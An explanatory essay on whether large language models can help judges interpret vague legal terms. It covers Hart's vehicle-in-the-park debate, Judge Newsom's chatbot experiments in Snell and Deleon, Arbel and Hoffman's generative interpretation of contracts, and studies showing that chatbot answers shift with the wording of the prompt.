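# Can large language models resolve legal vagueness?

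## Vague words in law and how a language model answers questions about them

Laws and contracts use general words such as "vehicle", "flood" and "reasonable", and courts eventually face cases that these words neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude. Judges have long consulted dictionaries, earlier decisions and the purpose of the law in such cases. Since 2023, some judges and legal scholars have proposed also consulting large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on LLMs. Judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan used chatbots to interpret law in 2023 (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, 2025). In 2024, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom consulted several chatbots about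 an insurance contract and the federal sentencing guidelines. *Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2024) proposed using LLMs to predict what the parties to a contract had meant. How much a chatbot can contribute depends on why the text is unclear and on what the chatbot's answer is evidence of.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and gaps

Courts often call any unclear text "ambiguous". Philosophers and linguists use the word more narrowly, and they separate it from vagueness.

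A term is vague when it has borderline cases that its meaning does not settle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott gives the example of a bald tyre. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never seems to make a tyre bald. It follows that a tyre could keep losing molecules and never go bald, which is false. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox and disagree about where the reasoning fails. Some think there is a sharp boundary but nobody knows where it is; others think there is no fact to know about tyres in the middle of the series. A legislature can largely avoid the problem with a rule, which fixes the outcome by stated facts, such as a minimum tread depth or a speed of 65 miles per hour. Or it can enact a standard, such as a ban on careless driving, which leaves a judgement to whoever applies it.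 Endicott thinks standards are vague too, since no sensible theory of careless driving would make one molecule of rubber decisive.

A text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. *Pulsifer v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2024, concerned a statute offering sentencing relief to a defendant who "does not have" A, B and C, where each letter stands for an item in a criminal record. This could mean that only a defendant with all three loses the relief, or that any one of them is enough to lose it. Neither reading is especially vague, and the court has to choose between them.

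A gap is a matter that the legal text does not address. Suppose the general criminal law excuses people who break a rule out of necessity, and a legislature then creates a new offence without mentioning necessity. The defence still applies, as Endicott points out in *Notes to Law and Language* (2021), but a reader could not learn this from the words of the new offence alone.

### The vehicle in the park

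Drafters can foresee only some borderline cases. Lawyers say that general terms have an "open texture", meaning that cases can always arise that the drafters did not foresee and the term's meaning does not decide. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart held that a general word must have a "core of settled meaning", or people could not communicate with it, and that around the core there will always be a "penumbra of debatable cases".

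Deduction does not help a judge in the penumbra. The argument would be that no vehicles may enter the park, a toy car is a vehicle, and so it may not enter. The dispute is entirely about the second premise, and nothing about a toy car settles whether that premise is true. The judge therefore makes "a decision which is not dictated to him", in Hart's words, and has to take responsibility for it.

Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961, chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism") that better drafting would not remove this vagueness. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unsettled too. Those who banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet was worth excluding cars and buses, but not whether it was worth disappointing children with electric toy cars, because nobody had thought of those. The judge who rules on the toy car settles that question for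 the first time. Rules of interpretation reduce the doubt without removing it, since they also consist of general words. Hart did not regard the judge's choice as arbitrary, because the judge asks whether the new case is enough like the plain one in the respects that matter and can give reasons for the answer, though someone else might have had decent reasons for the opposite answer.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller challenged the core instead. His counterexample was a military truck, in working order, that some people want to set up in the park as a memorial. In ordinary talk the truck is a vehicle. But according to Schauer's *Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller thought nobody could know whether the rule excluded the truck without asking what the rule was for. If he was right, the legal question can remain open even when all the evidence about the word's meaning agrees.

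In *Garner v Burr*, an English case reported in 1951, Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and pulled it down the road behind his tractor. A statute made it an offence to use a vehicle on the road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle, but the appeal court held that they were wrong. The Lord Chief Justice granted that a dictionary would define a vehicle primarily as a wheeled conveyance for people or goods, and that the magistrates had not found that the coop was carrying anything. But the statute aimed, among other things, to protect road surfaces, and iron wheels damage them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two courts differed over how to weigh the principle that courts should pursue Parliament's purposes against the principle that criminal liability needs clear words. Everyone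 involved knew English well, and more facts about English usage would hardly have resolved the disagreement.

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, denied that cases like this normally leave the judge a free choice. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, Tom sues to enforce it, and the community is split over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious. Dworkin argued that the law can still have an answer when a word is vague, contrary to a common view among lawyers. That view assumes that a statute's effect on the law depends only on the abstract meaning of its words, but lawyers also have principles for deciding what force to give a vague word. One such principle, which Dworkin did not recommend, would let a vague statute change the earlier law only as far as the undisputed core of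 its language requires. Under that principle Tom's contract stands, so the case has a definite answer even though "sacrilegious" is vague.

Dworkin gave a logical answer to the objection that the border of the undisputed core is itself blurred. He argued that an opponent who sorts statements into true, false and neither has to accept that a statement in the "neither" class is not true, which is all the principle requires. He conceded in a footnote that a judge might still be unsure where a given contract falls, but insisted that this was his opponent's difficulty. For a working judge, though, the difficulty seems to arise on either view.

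Dworkin's account of the right answer starts from the settled law as a whole rather than from the vague word. He proposed that a legal claim is true if the best justification of that law supports it over its opposite. Lawyers judge a justification by how well it fits the existing law and by how good it is as political morality. In a legal system as developed as the American or the British one, he thought, ties would be "so rare as to be exotic". He did not accept that continuing disagreement among lawyers, or the lack of a proof, shows that a legal question has no right answer.

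This dispute affects how a machine can be tested on borderline cases. If Hart is right, there is often no right answer to score it against. If Dworkin is right, there nearly always is one, but there is no agreed way to establish it, so scoring is not much easier. Neither of them thought that counting how people use "vehicle" would decide the matter.

### Ordinary meaning and the older tools

Many American judges nevertheless start from usage. Textualism is the view that judges should apply the meaning of the text, not the purposes or intentions behind it. Textualists usually look for the ordinary meaning, which is what a legal text would convey to an ordinary competent speaker of the language. Textualism appeals partly because it restrains judges. If meaning is at least partly a fact about language, other people can check a judge's finding, and the judge's own preferences have less influence.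 According to Waldon and colleagues, the current Supreme Court Justices all practise some version of textualism when they read statutes. *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation* reports that a 2021 Google Scholar search of American case law found about 223,000 cases containing "ordinary meaning".

Judges have traditionally used dictionaries to interpret vague words. A dictionary lists a word's possible meanings, but it often gives little help in deciding which meaning a statute uses or exactly what that meaning covers. Judges can also look through several dictionaries for a definition they prefer, and the Supreme Court now frequently cites several at once.

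Courts have more recently begun to use corpus linguistics, which studies language through searchable electronic collections of texts. In *Judging Ordinary Meaning*, Lee and Mouritsen (2018) applied the method to Hart's rule against vehicles in a park. They examined the words that tend to occur near "vehicle" and the sentences in which it appears to see whether bicycles and aeroplanes count. Such searches measure frequency, so they reveal typical uses much better than rare but acceptable ones. People who write about a bicycle usually call it a bicycle, but they might still agree that it is a vehicle.

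Surveys put the question to speakers directly. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested from the bench that a poll of 100 ordinary speakers of English might be the most useful method. In *Pulsifer*, a team of lawyers and linguists reported how ordinary Americans understood sentences built like the disputed statute, and Justice Neil Gorsuch referred to the results in his dissent. *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (Grove 2022) describes research in which other scholars use surveys to check judges' work, comparing respondents' answers with the conclusions of textualist opinions. A survey measures how one sample of people reacts to one wording. Lee and Mouritsen, defending corpus methods against a critic who had relied on surveys, objected that surveys give no privileged access to linguistic competence and that the critic's data left out the word's grammatical and practical context.

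These tools can give different results for the same word without any of them being faulty, because one shows the word's possible senses, another its frequent uses, and another how respondents judge it. Contracts raise a further difficulty because the court usually wants to know what the particular parties meant, and two traders may have shared an understanding that dictionaries and surveys of strangers would miss.

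### How a chatbot produces its answer

A chatbot is built on a model that repeatedly performs one operation. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from Waldon and colleagues, the text is "For a long time I went to bed", and a good model gives "early" a high probability and "crackers" a low one.

The probabilities come from training. The model is a neural network, a layered series of calculations that depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Developers then run the network on trillions of examples and repeatedly adjust the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

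A model at this stage continues text but is not yet good at answering questions. Developers therefore train it further on selected pairs of instructions and responses, a process called instruction fine-tuning. They then carry out preference alignment. In one common form, people compare two replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and developers use those marks to make replies of the preferred kind more likely. The finished chatbot usually also has a system prompt, a text hidden from the user that instructs it to be helpful, balanced and inoffensive. So a reply about the word "vehicle" reflects raters' preferences and a company's instructions as well as the original training text, as critics of the method emphasize.

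When a user sends a question (the prompt), the software joins it to the system prompt and runs the whole text through the network, which outputs probabilities for the next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. It then runs the longer text through the network and draws again, repeating this until the reply is complete. An early draw can affect the rest of the reply. If a reply begins with "Yes", for example, the likely continuations are the ones that fit a "Yes".

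Temperature is the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the more likely tokens. At 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, so the software takes the most likely token each time.

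Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no", in one word, when asked whether an electric toy car is a vehicle, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1. The chance that ten separate runs all produce "yes" is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the probability of "yes" were 0.7, the chance would be about 3%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or nearly 0.99, and the chance of ten "yes" answers to about 88%. At temperature 0, all ten answers would be "yes" even if the model had given "yes" a probability of only 0.51 at temperature 1.

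Repeating the question therefore measures how consistent the model is with itself, not how well it agrees with speakers. Suppose 40 people in 100 would call the toy car a vehicle. The model would still answer "yes" nine times in ten, or every time at temperature 0, and more runs would not reveal that those people disagree. The 0.9 might happen to match the share of speakers who would say yes for some words, but the model is trained first to predict text and then to give replies that raters like, not to estimate that share. The only way to find out whether the two match is to ask people as well, and scholars have done so for GPT and the word "vehicle".

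### Three questions for a model

A judge can ask a chatbot quite different questions about the toy car, and it will answer each by the same process. That process does not determine what would make an answer right.

The question "What does 'vehicle' mean?" is about how people use a word. Readers can check a language model's answer against dictionaries, corpora and surveys, though these do not always agree. In a contract case, the judge may instead need to determine what the parties meant by the word, and general usage is only indirect evidence of that.

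To answer "Does 'vehicle' in this rule cover an electric toy car?", the model has to apply the word to facts. For an ordinary car, the answer follows almost at once from the word's meaning, except in cases like Fuller's truck. For the toy car, it depends on the rule's purpose, earlier decisions and, if Hart is right, a choice that someone has to make. Judge Newsom has asked chatbots both to describe how a word is used and to apply it to facts, and he considers them better suited to the first task. Arbel and Hoffman are more enthusiastic about the technology, but they also leave it to judges to decide whether a word's meaning is plain enough to settle the dispute, a decision they call normative.

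"Should the child's parents have to pay the fine?" is a question about who should win, and the answer doesn't depend only on whether the toy car is a vehicle. Even if it is, the parents may win because the child was fleeing a dog and the law recognises necessity as a defence, or because a court will not punish anyone under a rule whose wording is doubtful. If the toy car falls outside the rule, they may still lose under a different rule about noise.

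## The case for consulting language models

Newsom first experimented with chatbots in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), an Eleventh Circuit case about a trampoline. James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, had sunk the trampoline into a family's back garden. He dug and drained a pit, built a block wall to hold back the earth, capped the wall with wood and lowered the trampoline in. A few years later a girl fell off it and hit her face on the wood, according to her father's lawsuit. Snell's liability policy covered only injuries that arose from "landscaping", and his insurer refused to defend him, arguing that installing a trampoline was not landscaping.

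### Two questions about "landscaping"

The policy did not define "landscaping", so Newsom looked in dictionaries. Webster's described altering the plant cover of a natural landscape, while Oxford included adding ornamental features to improve how an area looks. Snell's lawyers had quoted Wikipedia, which counted "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". Newsom could not find a test that worked. If landscaping had to be natural, walkways and accent lights would not count. If it had to serve appearance, regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement would not count, though he had once done that and thought of it as landscaping. Photographs of Snell's work did not look like landscaping to him, but he could not explain why, and he did not want to decide a case on instinct.

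Half in jest, Newsom wondered aloud what ChatGPT would say about the question, and a law clerk asked it for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". ChatGPT replied that the word refers to altering the visible features of an area of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, and gave planting, paths, fences and water features as examples. This matched Newsom's own sense of the word. He was wary of accepting an answer because he liked it, so he also asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and ChatGPT answered yes. Google's Bard, since replaced by Gemini, gave a similar definition but replied that the trampoline counted under a broad definition and not under a narrower one limited to vegetation, and that there was "no right or wrong answer". Bard's reply described the problem better, since the dictionaries had already shown that the trampoline was a borderline case.

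Both chatbots' definitions closely resemble the Wikipedia wording that was already in Snell's brief. ChatGPT's definition uses "altering" the visible features of an area of land, and Bard's uses "modifying" them. The chatbots may therefore have been repeating one well-known definition more than summing up how millions of people use the word. That definition is also so broad that, read literally, it would cover building a garage.

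The court decided the case on Snell's insurance application, not on the chatbots' answers. Snell had ticked "No" to the question of whether he built or erected recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy. The court held that he would lose even if it read "landscaping" in his favour.

### Newsom's argument

Newsom joined that decision and wrote separately to propose that judges consider LLMs alongside dictionaries and the traditional rules of interpretation. His main reason was that judges seeking ordinary meaning are trying to learn how people talk, and LLMs are trained on what people have written. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned from more than 400 billion words, and Newsom understood such data to range from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. He inferred that a model can predict how ordinary people use a word. That inference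 rests on the first stage of training, and he did not discuss preference alignment.

He also valued the models' handling of context. A dictionary lists both the flying bat and the baseball bat, whereas a model can usually identify the intended meaning from the sentence. His queries were free, and any litigant could repeat them. He considered surveys of the public "wildly impractical" for working judges, and he cited the criticism that people who compile a corpus have too much discretion over what to include.

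Newsom argued that consulting a language model is relatively transparent compared with consulting a dictionary. Few readers know how editors choose and order the definitions in a dictionary, and judges rarely explain why they quoted one dictionary and not another. Newsom printed his questions and the full replies in an appendix, which lets readers see what he asked, and recommended that other judges do the same. Readers still can't see what data the companies used to train the models, and Newsom admitted that he was unsure himself.

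Newsom considered several objections. Chatbots hallucinate, which means they produce false statements, such as citations to cases that do not exist. He thought this was a serious problem, but less so when a judge asks about a word's general meaning than when a lawyer asks for a specific fact. People with little internet access may contribute less to the training data, so their usage may count for less. Chatbots can also miss regional meanings. In parts of the United States a "toboggan" is a knitted cap, but ChatGPT described only the sled. Newsom answered that much printed text ends up online and that dictionaries also depend on written sources. Dictionaries may therefore have the same fault, but that does not correct it in chatbots.

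Lawyers and judges might also try different models or rephrase a question until they get the answer they want, and an AI company with a case in court might tamper with its own product. As a remedy, Newsom proposed disclosing every query and consulting more than one model. In response to the fear of "robo judges", he said a judge should not take a chatbot's definition, apply it mechanically to the facts and enter judgment.

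For the same reason, he came to think that only his first question had been proper, since models were best used, like dictionaries, to find out how people understand a word. This limit makes his proposal easier to defend but less useful in a case like Snell's. Newsom already had several definitions of "landscaping" and was stuck on whether the word covered this trampoline. A judge given another definition would still have to decide that without the model's help.

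### Thirty answers about physical restraint

Newsom returned to the subject that September in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Deleon* (2024). Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter, taken the money, and left, all in about a minute and apparently without touching anyone. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a higher sentence if a robber "physically restrained" somebody, and earlier decisions of the court had applied this to any robber who left the victim no alternative but to comply. All three judges thought those decisions had misread the words, but a three-judge panel has to follow precedent, so they upheld the increase, and the models again had no effect on the result.

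Newsom was interested in "physically restrained" because it is a phrase. Dictionaries define the two words separately, and a reader has to combine the definitions. That works well enough here, but it fails for a phrase like "white noise", which does not mean noise that is white. A language model learns from whole phrases as people use them, so Newsom thought it might help where dictionaries cannot.

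ChatGPT and Claude both defined "physically restrained" as Newsom expected. When he asked Claude again, he got a slightly different answer, which unsettled him because a printed dictionary gives the same definition every time. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, starting a new conversation each time. The thirty replies varied in length and examples, but they consistently described bodily contact or the use of an object, such as handcuffs, straps or a locked room. Newsom called this shared content the "common core" and took it to be the ordinary meaning. Under that meaning, pointing a gun at someone does not physically restrain them.

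Newsom also argued that the variation in the models' answers was a point in their favour. If a pollster could ask every speaker of American English what "physically restrained" means, the answers would differ in wording but overlap in substance. Models trained on real people's language might be expected to do the same. But he also gave a technical explanation for the variation, that chatbots' default settings deliberately introduce randomness. A user can remove this kind of variation by lowering the temperature setting, so it is weak evidence of how far speakers agree.

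Some of the differences were also substantive. Several of Claude's ten replies listed blocking a person's path as a form of physical restraint, and others did not. Federal appeals courts have had to decide such cases. In one, robbers pointed guns at their victims, told them not to move and blocked one victim's way, and the court upheld the longer sentence. The replies agree on the easy cases but differ on borderline ones, where a court would most want help.

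### Predicting what the parties to a contract meant

While Newsom wanted to know how the public uses a word, Arbel and Hoffman wanted to estimate what two particular parties would have said their contract meant when they made it. They argued that courts do this badly. Judges who trust their own sense of plain meaning tend to overestimate how many people share it, and in one experiment they even overestimated how many other judges would agree with them. Hearing evidence about negotiations and trade customs may correct the mistake, but it makes litigation more expensive, and most people already cannot afford to sue over a contract. Arbel and Hoffman proposed LLMs as a cheap check and demonstrated several techniques on real disputes, using models available in 2023.

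The first dispute followed Hurricane Katrina, when the levees of New Orleans failed. Insurance policies excluded damage from "flood", and policyholders argued that the word did not cover water released by human negligence. A federal appeals court held that it unambiguously did, after consulting four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises. Arbel and Hoffman used embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model assigns to pieces of text so that related texts receive similar lists. If **a** and **b** are the lists for two texts, the cosine distance between them is

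1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

This distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. Because such results are fragile, the authors used ten embedding models to measure how far the exclusion clause lay from phrases describing various causes of damage. Phrases about floods were at similar distances from the clause whether the cause was natural or human, which the authors read as support for the court. The same measurement counted against the Louisiana courts' refusal to treat water from a burst main as an excluded flood.

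The technique's weakness is that a short distance shows only that two texts are related in some way, while a judge needs to know whether one includes the other. "Fire" was closer to the exclusion clause than "tears of joy" was, possibly because fire is another hazard that people insure against.

In the other cases, the paper puts questions to chatbots. Jennie and Mark Famiglio had a prenuptial agreement under which the amount Mark owed Jennie depended on how long they had been married when "a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage is filed". Jennie filed for divorce after seven years, dropped the case, and filed again after ten. The first petition entitled her to $2.7 million and the second to $4.2 million. A Florida court chose the first, reasoning that if a golf club tells players to stop when "a thunderstorm approaches", it means the first thunderstorm. GPT-4's answer favoured the second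 petition. The paper also examines the word-by-word probabilities of an older model, which gave "second" a higher probability than "first" after the opening word "The". It warns against taking such numbers literally, since a sentence that begins "The first filing" could go on to say that the first filing does not control.

*Trident Center* concerned a $56 million loan. Under the contract, the borrowers "shall not have the right to prepay", but another clause set a fee for prepayment in some cases of default. Judge Alex Kozinski thought that the contract plainly forbade early repayment, but that California law required him to let the borrowers offer outside evidence of a different meaning. Arbel and Hoffman gave the contract to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2 and asked each model the same question many times. On a scale from 0 (the borrowers' reading was wrong) to 100 (it was right), the mean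 score was about 41. They concluded that the models' answers on the whole supported Kozinski's reading, though with less certainty than he had, and that the court should not have admitted more evidence.

That conclusion depends on what the models were scoring. The article describes the question in one place as how likely it was that the parties meant to allow early repayment, and in another as whether the language could reasonably be read that way. A score of 41 counts against the borrowers if the models were scoring likelihood. But the test under California law is whether the reading is reasonable, and on that question the score arguably helps the borrowers, because a reading can be reasonable without being the more likely one.

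In their test of *Ellington v. EMI*, Arbel and Hoffman tried to reduce the influence of any one wording of the question. Duke Ellington's 1961 contract split foreign royalties after deducting foreign publishers' fees, and it bound EMI and any "other affiliate". EMI later replaced the outside publishers with its own companies and kept deducting fees. New York's highest court held that the phrase unambiguously meant affiliates that existed in 1961, so Ellington's grandson lost. Arbel and Hoffman had GPT-4 write 20 versions of the question, and they put each version ten times to each of three models, for 600 answers. The most common answer was that the phrase included later affiliates, contrary to the court's ruling, although Llama-2's answers gave EMI's position some support. All 20 versions came from one original question, so the method tests sensitivity to phrasing better than it tests whether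 the question was fair.

In *Haines v. City of New York*, the city had agreed in 1924 to build and run a sewage system for an upstate community to protect its own water supply, but the contract did not state for how long. The court decided that the duty lasted until the city no longer needed the water, but that the city did not have to enlarge an overloaded plant. GPT-4's and Claude 2's answers were broadly consistent with the court's on duration, since neither supported the city's claim that it could withdraw at will. Their answers differed on whether the city had to enlarge the plant. GPT-4's answer firmly contradicted the court's and cited a clause the court had neglected, about extending the sewers as the population grew. Claude 2's was closer to the court's view. It is hard to say what would make either answer correct, because if the parties never thought about an overloaded plant, they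 had no intention about it for a model to predict.

Arbel and Hoffman acknowledged that these demonstrations prove little. They called the results sensible but did not claim to have shown that they were correct, because in most contract disputes nobody independently knows what the parties intended. They described their cases as a curated tour of "greatest hits". They warned that models tend to overstate their confidence, favour the majority's usage over private or minority meanings, and learn from texts written after the contract, including court decisions. The last problem affects their own examples, several of which are staples of law school teaching and may well have been in the models' training data.

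They left judges to decide how clear is clear enough. They claimed that the method is cheap, that it is good enough for many ordinary cases, and that others can repeat it if the judge discloses the model and the prompts. Parties could use their contract to exclude the method or to name the model they wanted.

### From word meanings to common knowledge

*Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024), by Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams, compared GPT's answers about the word "vehicle" with the results of human surveys. Neither Newsom nor Arbel and Hoffman made such a comparison. Newsom cited the paper for the idea of asking a model the same question many times and recording how often the answer is yes. The survey comparison addresses whether that percentage rises and falls with the percentage of people who answer yes, which Newsom's own experiments left open.

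Judges on the D.C. Court of Appeals then used a chatbot for a purpose other than interpreting words in *Ross v. United States* (2025). Niya Ross had left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car with the windows open a few inches for over an hour on a day when the temperature reached 98°F (37°C). A trial judge convicted her of failing to give the dog proper protection from the weather. The appeals court reversed the conviction by two votes to one. The prosecution had not proved how hot the car was or that Cinnamon showed signs of distress, and the majority held that common knowledge could not replace that evidence.

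Judge Deahl, dissenting, thought that most people would find the danger obvious. According to the National Law Review, he asked ChatGPT whether it could say beyond a reasonable doubt that such conditions created a strong likelihood of harm to a dog, and it answered yes. The majority responded by asking ChatGPT about the car in an earlier case, where the court had found too little evidence that a ten-year-old Dodge was worth $1,000. ChatGPT valued the car at $3,000 to $5,000. The majority pointed out that ChatGPT's confidence did not match what the law accepts as proof.

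Deahl responded by asking ChatGPT about the car with the standard of proof in the question. It replied more guardedly that the car was probably worth more than $1,000, but that whether this was true beyond a reasonable doubt depended on other facts. Each side therefore got a reply that suited its argument, and the wording of the question seems to explain much of the difference. Both sides also doubted that ChatGPT was a good proxy for common knowledge.

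Judge Howard, who joined the majority, wrote separately about the use of AI in courts. He approved of what both colleagues had done, because neither had let the chatbot decide the case or typed in anything confidential. He worried more about other uses, such as uploading briefs to a service that keeps and trains on its users' data. The D.C. Court of Appeals announces which judges will hear a case only the week before argument, so a judge who uploaded the briefs earlier could reveal who was on the panel before the parties knew.

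## The case against relying on their answers

Waldon and colleagues, four linguists and a law professor, argue that judges should not consult chatbots the way Newsom did. They object to the "direct query", in which a judge asks a chatbot what a legal term means and treats the reply as evidence of its meaning. They think the direct query's appeal rests on four myths: that chatbots learn from everyday language, that developers train them to make correct statements about language, that a chatbot can accurately report the patterns in its training text, and that chatbots are less open to bias than older tools such as dictionaries.

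### From training text to a definition

Newsom argued mainly that models learn from what ordinary people write. That is roughly true of the first stage of training, but developers write or generate much of the text for the later stages. Waldon and colleagues asked two OpenAI models for a haiku about Georgetown University's football team. GPT-4o wrote one. The older davinci-002, which has had only the first stage of training, continued the request as if it came from a competition notice, adding that the winners would get a free pass to the next game. Judges consult models like GPT-4o, whose later training consists largely of isolated requests and replies, some of them produced from templates or by other models. Even the first stage now includes a good deal of computer code and machine-written prose.

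Later training might still teach a chatbot to describe English well, but the authors found some poor teaching material in two public datasets. In one, from the AI company Hugging Face, the approved paraphrases of "what we have expected" include "what we have waited". In the other, from Nvidia, a model offered "ring", "wing", "king" and "stung" as rhymes for "flung", and raters gave the reply 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness. The authors admit that these are only a few entries, and they did not measure whether such entries make a chatbot's definitions worse.

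A chatbot's statements about language may also differ from the probabilities it assigns to words. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy found in 2023 that models generally give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", but their answers about whether a sentence is good English can conflict with those probabilities. A model might therefore treat "landscaping" as an unlikely word for installing play equipment and still answer yes when a judge asks whether it fits. It may be imitating the many dictionaries, textbooks and forum posts about words in its training text, as the Wikipedia-like definitions in *Snell* suggest.

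A proponent can accept all of this and reply that a court only needs the answers to match people's understanding of the words, however the model arrived at them. If the answers match, flaws in the training data matter much less. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which defends the use of models in contract cases, cites several studies in which models reproduced people's judgements on legal tasks.

### Changing the question

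For their article *Artificial Meaning?*, Thomas Lee and the linguist Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's trampoline question 100 times. ChatGPT answered yes 68 times. It answered 18 times that the work could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and 14 times that it could be if some condition held. When Lee and Egbert told ChatGPT that its yes was wrong, it changed its answer, and it gave the new answer again when they repeated the original question.

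No judge would publish an exchange like that, so Waldon and colleagues tested whether a neutral-looking question could have the same effect. They used Ministral-8B-Instruct, a small model from Mistral that anyone can download. They set the temperature to 0.1 and fixed the random seed, the number the software uses to start its random draws, so that others could reproduce the replies.

They began with Newsom's wording, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" Ministral replied that it can be, although "hardscaping", a subset of landscaping, was more accurate. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", Ministral replied that the work is not typically landscaping and suggested names such as "recreational structure installation".

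When asked Newsom's question about "physically restrained", Ministral gave a definition about physical force or means, such as holding someone or tying them up. When asked "what kinds of meanings are associated with the phrase" in ordinary English, it listed six, the last of which was a feeling of being held back emotionally or psychologically. The paper treats this as another contradiction, but it is less convincing than the trampoline result because a request for kinds of meanings invites a list, and the other five items still concerned bodily movement. The experiment used one small model, two phrases and a single reply to each prompt, and the paper presents it as a proof of concept.

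Newsom's remedy was to consult several models and disclose every query. Waldon and colleagues agree but go further, recommending that judges also use several prompts, publish all the settings and choose models that anyone can download. Companies change their chatbots without notice, and ChatGPT by default draws on a user's earlier conversations, so a published prompt may not let the other party repeat the test. Companies could solve this by keeping old versions available. Even with a disclosure rule, readers have to trust the judge to report the prompts that gave unwelcome answers.

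Arbel and Hoffman argue that the method only has to be harder to misuse than the alternatives, not perfect. In their view, judges can already pick the dictionary that suits them, and a lawyer's brief frames the question at least as heavily as a prompt does. Waldon and colleagues accept the comparison with dictionaries but conclude that chatbots offer no advantage. They add that judges have had decades to learn to distrust selective quotation from dictionaries, whereas people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has given them an answer. When a lawyer files a brief, the other side also normally files one in response. Arbel and Hoffman's defence is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfection, but it gives up much of what attracted textualists to chatbots, which was the hope of restraining judges better than the old tools do.

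Another fault of asking for "the ordinary meaning" of a word is that the question leaves out the rest of the sentence. A rule against "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" arguably does not cover roller skates, while a rule against "cars, bicycles, skateboards, wheelchairs, and other vehicles" arguably does. A judge can correct this by giving the chatbot the whole clause, as Arbel and Hoffman did. A survey that asks about a word on its own has the same fault.

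### Nine ways to ask about insurance

Purushothama, Min and colleagues, including Waldon and Schneider, later ran a much larger test in *Prompting from the bench* (2026). They gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes. In one, a policy covers a car's "accessories", and an accident damages the owner's GPS navigator, which was in the car. The model had to decide whether the policy covered the loss, based only on how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory".

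The researchers put each dispute to each model in nine formats. In two, they asked whether the policyholder was covered, once with "yes or no" and once with "no or yes". In a third, they asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered. In four more, they asked whether the model agreed, or whether it disagreed, with the statement that the policyholder was covered or the statement that the policyholder was not covered. The last two were multiple choice, with the options in either order. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to each possible answer as its first token and counted the likelier one as its judgement, rather than reading whole replies.

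Only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute produced the same judgement in all nine formats. Some models' answers hardly varied with the facts. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models gave the same answer in at least 127 of the 138 disputes, and three of those six gave it in all 138.

However, agreement across all nine formats is a strict test. One format asks whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered, which people also find hard to follow. Asking whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was covered produced a judgement that conflicted with the model's own majority answer in about 61% of pairings, compared with about 9% for the plain yes-or-no question. Even without the four most disruptive formats, the remaining five agreed only 33% of the time. GPT-4 was more consistent than most models, with at least seven of the nine formats agreeing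 in 125 of the 138 disputes.

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract questions from Arbel and Hoffman's article. He found that models' answers shifted considerably with the wording. *Generative Gap Filling* objects that Choi reports how widely the scores spread but not how often the verdict changes, which is what matters to the parties. Purushothama and colleagues did count changes in the verdict, though in older models.

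The models the researchers tested are old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, GPT-4 from 2023, and the versions of Llama 3, OLMo 2, Gemma and Ministral from 2024. The researchers mostly chose models with little training after pretraining because Newsom had argued that the sheer quantity of training text makes a model informative. Their results are good evidence against that argument but weaker evidence about the chatbots a judge would use today.

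Newer models seem to do better on this point. In a 2026 follow-up, Dawson Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider tested OpenAI's GPT-5 (released in August 2025) with fewer formats and new human answers. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes of format when it reasoned before answering, but it still did not match people's judgements well. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* took expert prompts from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, and rewrote them as a calm or a distressed layperson might. The rewording significantly affected some of the three frontier models tested and hardly affected at least one.

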